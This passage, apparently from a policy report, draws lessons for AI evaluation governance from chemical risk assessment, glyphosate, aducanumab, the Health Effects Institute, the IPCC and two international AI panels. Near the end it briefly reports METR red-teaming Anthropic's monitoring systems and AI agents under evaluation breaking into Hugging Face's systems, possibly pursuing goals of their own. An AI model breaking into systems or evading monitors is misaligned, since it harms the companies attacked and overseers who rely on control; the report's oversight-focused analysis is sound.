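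Standards for AI evaluation could cause the same problem. If regulators accept only evaluations that meet a detailed standard for records and access, they may ignore an academic who finds a serious flaw using an ordinary user account. It would be safer for regulators to use the standard to decide how far to trust a study's description of what was done, and to judge separately whether the test suited the question.

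### The Red Book and its default assumptions

In the 1970s US agencies often produced very different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same animal studies, because they filled gaps in the evidence differently. Companies and public interest groups both sued. Congress had the FDA commission advice from the National Academy of Sciences, whose research council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. Regulators call it the Red Book. It divided the assessment of a risk into four steps:

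- Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a particular harm at all.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the chance of harm changes with the dose.
- Exposure assessment asks how much of the substance people actually take in.
- Risk characterisation combines the answers into an estimate of harm, with its uncertainties.

The committee distinguished these steps from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk in light of costs, law and public values. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what chemical regulation can teach AI policy, explains that without this distinction, officials could adjust an assessment to suit a policy they already wanted, or present a policy choice as a scientific finding.

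However, the committee did not think assessment could be free of policy, and it did not want separate organisations to do the two jobs. It listed dozens of points at which assessors must choose between plausible assumptions, and said these choices could involve policy as well as science. It therefore recommended written guidelines that would fix default assumptions in advance and apply to every chemical. A company could still argue that a default was wrong, but assessors would find it harder to pick whichever assumption gave a convenient answer.

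An invented example shows how much a default can matter. Researchers feed a chemical to groups of 50 rats throughout their lives. No tumours appear in the unexposed rats or in those given 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but ten of the 50 rats given 100 milligrams develop them. People take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day.

One default, called linear no-threshold, assumes that every dose carries some risk and that the added risk falls in a straight line from the high-dose result to zero at zero dose. The added risk is then 0.20 ÷ 100, or 0.002, per milligram. At 0.01 milligrams it is 0.00002, or 20 extra cancers per million people exposed throughout their lives.

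Another default assumes that doses below some threshold are harmless. Assessors take the highest dose that had no visible effect on rats, 10 milligrams. They divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. That gives a safe dose of 0.1 milligrams. Actual intake is a tenth of this, so the expected number of cancers is zero.

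| | Straight line to zero | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers among 10 million people | 200 | 0 |
| Highest daily dose allowed, per kilogram | 0.0005 mg | 0.1 mg |

The limit in the first column assumes that regulators accept a lifetime risk of one in a million, which is a risk management decision. The two limits differ by a factor of 200, and we cannot tell from the rats which is right. If the straight line were correct, about 2% of rats would develop tumours at 10 milligrams, and there would still be a 36% chance that none in a group of 50 did.

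AI evaluators face the same gap. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reporting zero would reassure people, and reporting 6% might alarm them. A rule set before the test for which figure to report would at least prevent the evaluator from choosing after seeing which one the developer or the donors would prefer.

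### Critics of the Red Book and recent changes to defaults

Industry critics said that agencies chose cautious defaults at every step and so exaggerated the risk. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, by contrast, called risk assessment "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and thought that the search for ever more precise numbers could become a permanent excuse for delay. The risk communication expert Peter Sandman argued that experts considered only how likely and how bad a harm was, while the public also cared about matters such as who had imposed the risk and whether it trusted them. He warned that ignoring these concerns would discredit the experts' numbers too.

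The research council partly accepted these criticisms. In 1994 it asked the EPA to state more clearly what evidence would justify departing from a default, and in 1996 it recommended involving affected people from the start, when assessors decide which questions to ask. AI evaluators who study only catastrophic risks may face the problem Sandman described, since many people are more concerned about issues such as surveillance or chatbots for children.

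Political leaders can also change defaults without new evidence. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model for radiation and the principle of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable. In 2021, the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model. The order, part of an effort to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, stated that such models "lack sound scientific basis" and gave the commission eighteen months to set fixed limits.

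Scientists can reasonably argue about the model because nobody has directly measured the effect of very low doses, as Weinberg's calculation about eight billion mice suggests. A president can also reasonably decide to accept more risk in return for more electricity. But the order cited no evidence against the model and presented this policy decision as a correction of the science, which is the confusion the Red Book was meant to prevent.

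The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has judged the toxicity of individual chemicals for nearly forty years, and many regulations depend on its findings. In a memo, the agency's deputy administrator has told staff to stop using IRIS and to let the policy offices, which write the rules, make these judgements. Chris Frey, who ran EPA research under President Biden, objected that decisions would now dictate the science. IRIS did have faults, and in 2011 a National Academies panel criticised its draft assessment of formaldehyde for unclear methods. But the panel wanted IRIS to explain its methods better, whereas the memo takes the work away from it.

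Writing a default down therefore makes changes to it visible, though a government that wants a different answer can still change it. Everyone can see that the president's order is about the linear no-threshold model. If an AI evaluator has never published its assumptions, outsiders may not notice when they change.

### Glyphosate: two agencies and two sets of rules

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, which Monsanto developed. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

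IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they followed different rules about what evidence to examine and how to interpret it. The usual explanation is that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people encounter. That difference is real, but it does not fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA also doubted that glyphosate was a carcinogen at all.

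| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Studies | Publicly available ones | Also unpublished company studies |
| Evidence of cancer in people | Limited | Very limited |
| Evidence of cancer in animals | Sufficient | Not convincing |

The ban on unpublished work kept out many industry studies that IARC could not inspect in full, but also some independent evidence. Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC panel, knew of unpublished results from a large study of American farm workers that found no link between glyphosate and cancer. According to a 2017 Reuters report, he testified that these results would have made the "probable" classification less likely. In 2018 the researchers published an updated analysis covering more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides, and again found no clear link.

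The agencies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. In one study, four groups of about 50 male mice received doses ranging from zero to 3% of their food. From the lowest dose to the highest, the numbers of mice with kidney tumours were 1, 0, 1 and 3. IARC used a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose increases, and the result was statistically significant. No difference is significant if each dosed group is compared separately with the undosed mice. The European assessors gave more weight to such comparisons and to tumour rates in untreated mice from other studies. They also doubted that effects at such an extreme dose meant much.

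In a 2019 paper, Charles Benbrook compared the evidence that IARC and the EPA used to assess whether glyphosate damages DNA. The EPA, which considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by companies, and 99% of these found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage. This difference resembles the sponsorship bias in drug trials, but journals may also favour positive results, and many of the published studies tested whole products instead of glyphosate alone. Benbrook has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. Christopher Portier, who advised the IARC panel and publicly defended its conclusion, later became a paid consultant to law firms bringing similar suits.

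Even without these ties, honest panels could have reached different conclusions by following their own rules. To find out how much the rules mattered, an outside body could ask two panels with similar members to judge the same evidence, one under each set of rules. The same experiment would be possible with AI evaluations, for example by telling only one panel to consider a developer's unpublished tests.

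### Ghostwriting and the retraction of the 2000 review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, so that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that this was how the company had handled the 2000 review.

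Even so, people kept citing the review without mentioning the email. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the review was in the top 0.1% of glyphosate papers by citations. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied its influence, asked the journal to retract it in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of the editors-in-chief, said theirs was the first complaint he had received. The retraction notice went online at the end of November 2025, although Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) gives the date as 5 December.

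Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being named as authors. Nestle (2026) quotes further grounds from the notice, including possible payments from Monsanto to the named authors that the paper did not disclose. Van den Berg also criticised the authors for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies to judge cancer risk when other studies existed. Williams, the only author still alive, did not reply to him. In the notice, Van den Berg takes no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

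Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the paper's acknowledgements properly described the company's help. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for discussions, but did not say that any of them had written the text. Williams's medical school looked into it in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

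*Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, a July 2026 editorial by Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 co-authors, calls on the journal to reverse its decision. They argue that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to competitors who would not have shared them, and that later reviews with access to those studies reached the same conclusion. They also object that Kaurov and Oreskes's research was funded by a foundation linked to campaigns against industry. Ten of the 66 declare work or testimony connected with glyphosate, and one of the later reviews the editorial cites lists a Monsanto employee as an author.

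The editorial is right that hidden authorship does not make a conclusion false. But a review depends heavily on its authors' judgement about which studies to trust, and readers thought that three outside experts had made that judgement. Because they did not know who had done the writing, they could not allow for the company's interest. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the toxicologist Ian Shaw calls it "exceptionally unusual" for editors to retract a paper over a conflict of interest.

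The paper's influence on regulators is harder to establish. The EPA cited it in its 2016 assessment but, according to The Spokesman-Review, says it does not rely directly on review articles. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the EPA's next assessment will not rely on the paper. Borgert and colleagues note that EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its conclusion.

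In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused Monsanto of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). According to Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026), the 7–2 decision rested on the EPA's finding that Roundup poses no cancer risk. But lawsuits uncovered the ghostwriting email and many of the documents on Monsanto and IBT. If an official judgement of safety prevents people from suing, it also removes one of the main ways to discover that the judgement was wrong. Lawmakers should consider this before they protect AI developers from lawsuits in return for passing an evaluation.

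### Aducanumab and a jointly written analysis

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. With later data included, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, often without symptoms.

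FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen to understand why the trials differed. There was a case for this, since patients had few treatments, the company knew its data best, and stopping the trials early had made them hard to interpret. But the FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for a November 2020 meeting of outside advisers, when they would normally write separate ones. The FDA's clinical reviewers supported the drug. An FDA statistician disagreed, and the agency included his review in the meeting papers.

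Ten of the eleven advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA nevertheless approved the drug in June 2021 under accelerated approval, which allowed it to rely on the removal of amyloid as a sign of likely benefit. It had not asked the advisers to consider that argument. Three of them resigned after the approval.

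The FDA's acting commissioner asked for an investigation a month later. In December 2022, two committees of the US House of Representatives published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (Aduhelm is aducanumab's brand name). They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found the agency had not properly recorded all its contacts. They called the approval process "rife with irregularities". In January 2025, the health department's inspector general reported concerns about how the FDA had used accelerated approval for three of 24 drugs, including aducanumab.

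The drug sold badly. Biogen halved its initial price of $56,000 a year, but in 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

This evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The inquiries show that Biogen sought close cooperation and benefited from the result, but not that it caused the FDA to abandon a view of the public interest that the agency would otherwise have held. FDA staff may have sincerely believed in the drug, and patient groups were also pressing for approval. The drug's commercial failure also does not prove that the amyloid theory was wrong, since a related antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval.

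The case shows that advisers can do their job and still have little effect if the agency is free to ignore them. Publishing the statistician's dissent was more useful, because doctors and insurers could see that the FDA's own staff disagreed. Medicare's decision mattered most, perhaps because a separate agency made it and asked a different question, which was whether treatment was reasonable and necessary for its patients.

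An embedded AI evaluator will often need the developer's help to understand a strange result, much as the FDA needed Biogen's. The evaluator could accept the help, keep a record of each contact, and still write its assessment alone. If its staff disagreed, it could publish both views.

### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, also works with industry, but it keeps funders, researchers and reviewers more separate. The EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines each provide about half of its core funding. The funders do not select the researchers or approve their reports. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a second, which has no part in that choice, reviews the results and publishes a commentary. The institute publishes results regardless of which funder they favor and takes no position on what the law should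 be.

Its best-known work concerned a Harvard study published in 1993. Douglas Dockery and colleagues had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one using American Cancer Society data, when it proposed limits on fine particles in the 1990s. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers refused to release it because they had promised participants confidentiality.

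In 1997 Harvard asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. One panel of experts oversaw the work and another group reviewed it afterwards. The team was given the confidential data, and it first audited them by comparing a sample of records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and recalculated the main result. It found a few errors, including a programming mistake that had lost about 1% of the follow-up time. The recalculated difference in death rates was 28% instead of 26%.

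Krewski's team then checked whether other reasonable choices would remove the effect. It tried different statistical models and adjusted for factors such as occupation, exercise and local economic conditions. The link between fine particles and deaths mostly survived, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and adjusting for it weakened the apparent effect of particles. The institute published the results in 2000.

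Car makers had helped pay for a study that supported tighter limits on pollution. This is good evidence that a jointly funded body can reach conclusions that some of its funders dislike. It is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which was also a funder and had already relied on the original studies. The institute's handling of an error found in 2002 strengthens that evidence. Researchers it funded found that a setting in widely used statistical software had inflated their estimate of how many deaths follow a day of high pollution. The corrected estimate was about half the original, and the institute published it along with corrections to similar studies.

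The reanalysis gave people good reason to believe the findings, but it did not end the political dispute over the EPA's right to act on them. Congress passed a law in 1998 that, as Henry and Conrad explain, lets the public request data from federally funded research that an agency cites in support of a rule. The law does not cover privately funded research that companies submit, though Henry and Conrad argue that other rules make its disclosure likely too. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the data behind the same air pollution studies.

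Developers and governments could fund a similar institute for AI, with one committee to choose the work and another to review it. The reanalysis took about three years, so this approach would be too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model. It would suit disputes that outlast any one model, such as whether a widely used benchmark predicts real harm or whether human uplift studies have been large enough to detect a danger. The reviewers would need the original prompts, outputs and grading. If this material was too dangerous or private to publish, they could examine it in confidence, as Krewski's team did.

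## Climate assessment and the AI panels modelled on it

The Health Effects Institute commissioned a new analysis of a disputed study, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Its authors read thousands of published studies and judge how much they establish. The team behind the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations, both newer than the IPCC, do similar work for AI. Like IPCC authors, their members often helped write the literature they assess.

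### How the IPCC produces a report

An assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The procedures, which the IPCC (2013) has amended several times since 1999, divide the work between scientists and governments:

1. Experts draft an outline, and governments decide whether to commission the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau elected by governments chooses from these lists and may add other experts. It aims for a mix of scientific views, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans.
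3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment.
4. The authors revise it, and experts and governments comment on the second draft.
5. The authors reply to the comments in writing. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.
6. Governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the full report without debating each line.

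Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributors for the 2013 volume on the physical science of climate. The 2021 equivalent received about 78,000 review comments.

The people best qualified to write a chapter have usually written some of the papers it covers. The procedures let them assess their own work but also involve people who may disagree with them. Each chapter has several authors, and experts who had no part in writing it review the drafts. Two to four review editors then check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The authors decide the final text, but they must record opposing views that are scientifically valid, and the review editors report separately to governments.

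AI evaluators who write testing standards could easily copy part of the climate assessment process by publishing every objection to a draft along with their answer. Readers could then see whether the writers had favoured their own methods and what reasons they gave.

The IPCC's procedure does less about who becomes an author. *Order of Scientific Assessment* argues that relations between IPCC authors reflect wider patterns of economic and cultural dominance. Reviewers from poorer countries can comment on a draft, but they have less influence than the people who wrote it.

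### The glacier error and the reforms of 2010 and 2011

The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. They could not melt nearly that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. The IPCC kept the claim even though one reviewer had pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing, and Japan's government had asked how certain it was.

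The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, two months after someone published emails stolen from climate scientists at a British university. The IPCC and the UN then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported that August that the process had worked well overall. But it found that review editors did not always use their authority, that some authors expressed high confidence in vague or poorly supported statements, and that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for authors. It suggested that such a policy consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work.

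The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Authors and review editors declare their interests, and IPCC officials examine the declarations in confidence. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict unless the person stands to gain from it, so it is unclear whether the policy covers scientists whose reputations depend on a particular theory. The policy does not exclude people who work in industry, and oil company employees have served as authors. An expert with a conflict can still take part if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict, but the IPCC should then publish its reasons.

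This exception would suit AI evaluation, where strict recusal might leave too few qualified people. But outsiders cannot see most of the declarations, so they have to trust the officials who judged them.

The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors, which anyone can report to its secretariat. If the chapter's authors deny the mistake and an initial review does not settle the matter, at least three experts who had no part in the chapter examine it. If everyone accepts that there is an error but they cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC publishes a notice that the point is contested. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so critics cannot use it to reopen a difference of opinion.

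A body that publishes AI evaluations could adopt a similar procedure with shorter deadlines than the IPCC's, which allow two months for each review.

### Words for confidence and likelihood

The IPCC already had standard terms for uncertainty, but its working groups used them differently. New guidance in 2010 asked all authors to use the same two scales. One describes likelihood, meaning the probability that something is true:

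| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The other scale describes confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. We can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads, because we understand coins well even though we cannot predict the toss.

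The 2021 report used both scales in its estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Those terms allow up to a 34% chance that the true figure is outside the likely range and up to a 10% chance that it is outside the very likely range. The report assigned high confidence to the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence to the upper limit of 5°C. The best estimate alone would not show that the evidence ruled out very low warming more firmly than very high warming.

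AI evaluators could use the same distinction. Suppose again that a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 50 independent attempts. If the evaluator considered every success rate equally plausible before testing, the probability that the true rate is below 5% would be 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or about 93%. The evaluator could call this "very likely". But the calculation accounts only for chance in those 50 attempts. If one team had spent two days on the prompts, the evaluator's confidence should be low, because a more skilled team might have made the model succeed.

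Readers can misunderstand terms even when they are standardized. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, even when they could look up the definitions. People understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside the words, so an evaluation report should print both.

### Tail risks, dissent and edits by governments

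Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, several of whom had written for the IPCC, argued in *Science* in 2007 that the panel's search for consensus could hide extreme outcomes. The IPCC's report that year projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the report's authors could not agree on how to estimate it. The numbers most people quoted therefore omitted the largest source of danger. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to show the full range of expert views and explain why experts disagreed.

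The IPCC could reply that its summary stated this omission and warned readers not to treat 59 centimetres as an upper limit. In later guidance, it advised authors to watch for groups that converge on a view and become overconfident. In its 2021 report, it said it could not rule out a rise of almost two metres by 2100 with very high emissions, though it had low confidence in this figure. That answers much of the original criticism, but it came 14 years after the summary.

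Emphasising extremes can also mislead people. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the many studies that presented a scenario with very high emissions as what would happen without new policies, because they thought that scenario had become unlikely. An AI panel that reports a small chance of catastrophe should say what would have to happen first and how many experts find it plausible.

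Approval by governments raises a separate concern. *Politics of Approval*, which examines how governments influence IPCC reports from the first outline onwards, describes the final approval session as their last chance to contain or change the message. Robert Stavins, an economist who led a chapter on international cooperation, complained in 2014 that governments had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject, and that any passage could be cut if it made a single government uncomfortable.

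Defenders point out that the authors attend the session and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters. Stavins himself said that his full chapter remained intact and recommended it to readers. The procedures do allow changes that make a chapter consistent with the summary, but the authors must list them. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved.

Katharine Mach and colleagues, who had helped run an IPCC working group, compared drafts of the summaries from 2013 and 2014. They found that the text grew by 17% to 53% during approval, mostly because governments asked for additions and clarifications. But length is a poor measure of whether governments softened the text, since they can remove one important sentence and add three harmless ones.

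Jasanoff found that scientific advisers and US agencies negotiate where science ends and policy begins. The IPCC does the same more openly, and its published drafts let outsiders see what governments changed. If a developer could edit an evaluator's report in private, outsiders could not see what the developer had changed.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2025, by contrast, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment. The working group's report, published in July, questioned how serious global warming would be. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding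 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for many limits on emissions.

Wright wrote that he had chosen the five for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions, but all five were known for doubting mainstream views on the severity of climate change. The report had no open review before publication, though the department invited comments afterwards.

More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages in September. They accused the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. In a separate report that month, the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. The department had disbanded the group by then.

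Two environmental organisations had meanwhile sued. A 1972 law requires committees advising the federal government to have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains. The working group had met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The department argued that the group was exempt because its members had only exchanged facts and information.

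Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025, though he found no irreparable harm and refused an injunction (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025)). The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim, and Young ordered the release of the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 he declared that the Energy Department had broken the law. His ruling concerned how the department had formed and run the group and did not decide whether the report was accurate.

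Oppenheimer and colleagues also wanted readers to see minority views, so appointing dissenters was not in itself the problem. But on a balanced committee with open review, the five would have had to answer objections before the government used their report. An official who found AI evaluators too alarmist, or too lenient, could choose a panel in the same way. The 1972 law might stop a US agency from doing this in secret, but it generally does not cover private evaluators who write a standard among themselves.

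### The two international AI panels

Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England backed an international report on the safety of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the text. Countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. If advisers still disagree with a near-final version, the report can include their views in footnotes or an appendix.

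The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member panel in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, 2026). The table compares both bodies with the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
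|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | Bureau elected by governments, mainly from nominations | The chair | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | More than 30 writers | The 40 members, with editing support |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No, their nominees advise | No |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Confidential declarations, which officials review | A principle of openness about contributors' interests | Members must disclose conflicts when nominated and while serving |
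| People from industry | Can be authors | Companies review drafts | Can be members |

Because the chair has the final say, no government can delete an awkward finding, and a new edition can come out about once a year. This also makes the Safety Report depend heavily on Bengio, who has publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its reviewers, but no listed writer names an AI developer as their employer.

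Evaluators, however, have a larger role in the Safety Report. One writer works for Apollo Research, and the UK's AISI, which tests models itself, provides part of the secretariat. They may help assess a literature that includes their own tests, just as IPCC authors may assess their own research. The IPCC publishes all review comments and replies, but the Safety Report's 2024 procedures did not require this.

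The UN panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, but richer countries opposed this, and the resolution left the panel to write most of its own rules.

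Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI produced the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) within about three months of their first meeting. The report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members do not necessarily endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that presenting a consensus hides disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They also criticise the report for warning about developers' assessments of their own models while relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

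The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It also omits members' individual declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish these in a searchable database, as they say the European Medicines Agency does, and to add recusal rules and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They stress that the lack of published declarations is not evidence of capture. Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

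Ahmed (2026) later alleged, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Published declarations would have let readers consider any such ties from the start.

The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel's members, according to the Inquirer, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia. Because governments do not approve the panel's text, they cannot easily weaken it, but those that dislike it can more easily ignore it.

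Critics of climate and AI assessments disagree about which risks get too little attention in consensus reports. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC gave too little attention to extreme outcomes. Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel concentrates on catastrophic risk and says too little about the harm AI already does, and they suspect this reflects the interests of its most prominent members. Both groups would learn more from a report that explained how its authors chose their topics and where they disagreed.

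The two AI bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN report cites the Safety Report for one of its main themes, that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear. When both reports reach the same conclusion, their judgements are not fully independent.

### Published evidence and secret access

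A panel that assesses published evidence does not need a developer's permission to work, so no company can punish it by withdrawing access. Anyone can read the same studies and check the panel's reasoning. The panel can also compare many tests and notice a shared weakness that an evaluator working on one model might miss. The UN panel can include experts on child safety or human rights as well as people who know how to test models.

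But a panel that relies on published evidence cannot fully correct for studies it doesn't know about, however careful its procedures. Oostrom found that unpublished trials explained most of the sponsorship effect in her data. Similarly, a fair summary of the AI literature will be too reassuring if developers publish only their reassuring tests, or too alarming if researchers mostly publish alarming demonstrations.

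An evaluator with confidential access can fill some of these gaps by testing a model before release, examining internal records and repeating a developer's experiment. METR, for example, attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems and found vulnerabilities that no review of published papers could have revealed. But outsiders cannot check findings that stay secret, and the developer may be able to end the work.

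An evaluator can also respond faster than a panel, though a panel can respond faster than the IPCC does. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the incident that September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. An investigator with full access to company records would have an advantage in reaching the first conclusion, which concerns events at particular companies. The second concerns AI training in general, and a panel can examine it by comparing the incident with other research. The UN panel's founding resolution gives it no power to demand a company's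 records, and Oweke notes that its briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports.

The IPCC lets authors cite evidence that is not public, but they must supply a copy, and reviewers can ask to see it. An AI panel could likewise refuse to rely on a secret evaluation unless some of its reviewers could inspect the records in confidence. If a developer refused, the panel could report that it had been unable to check the developer's claims. The EU's scientific panel can go further and ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer.

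## Public records of evaluators' money, jobs and personal ties

AI evaluators tend to publish more about their interests than the UN panel does. Critics have found many ties to developers in the evaluators' funding pages, staff biographies and reports, but much less evidence that any of these ties changed a result.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. In August 2026, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme based at the conference organiser TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Longview Philanthropy, which pools money from many donors. The UK's AISI, itself an evaluator, also helps fund METR.

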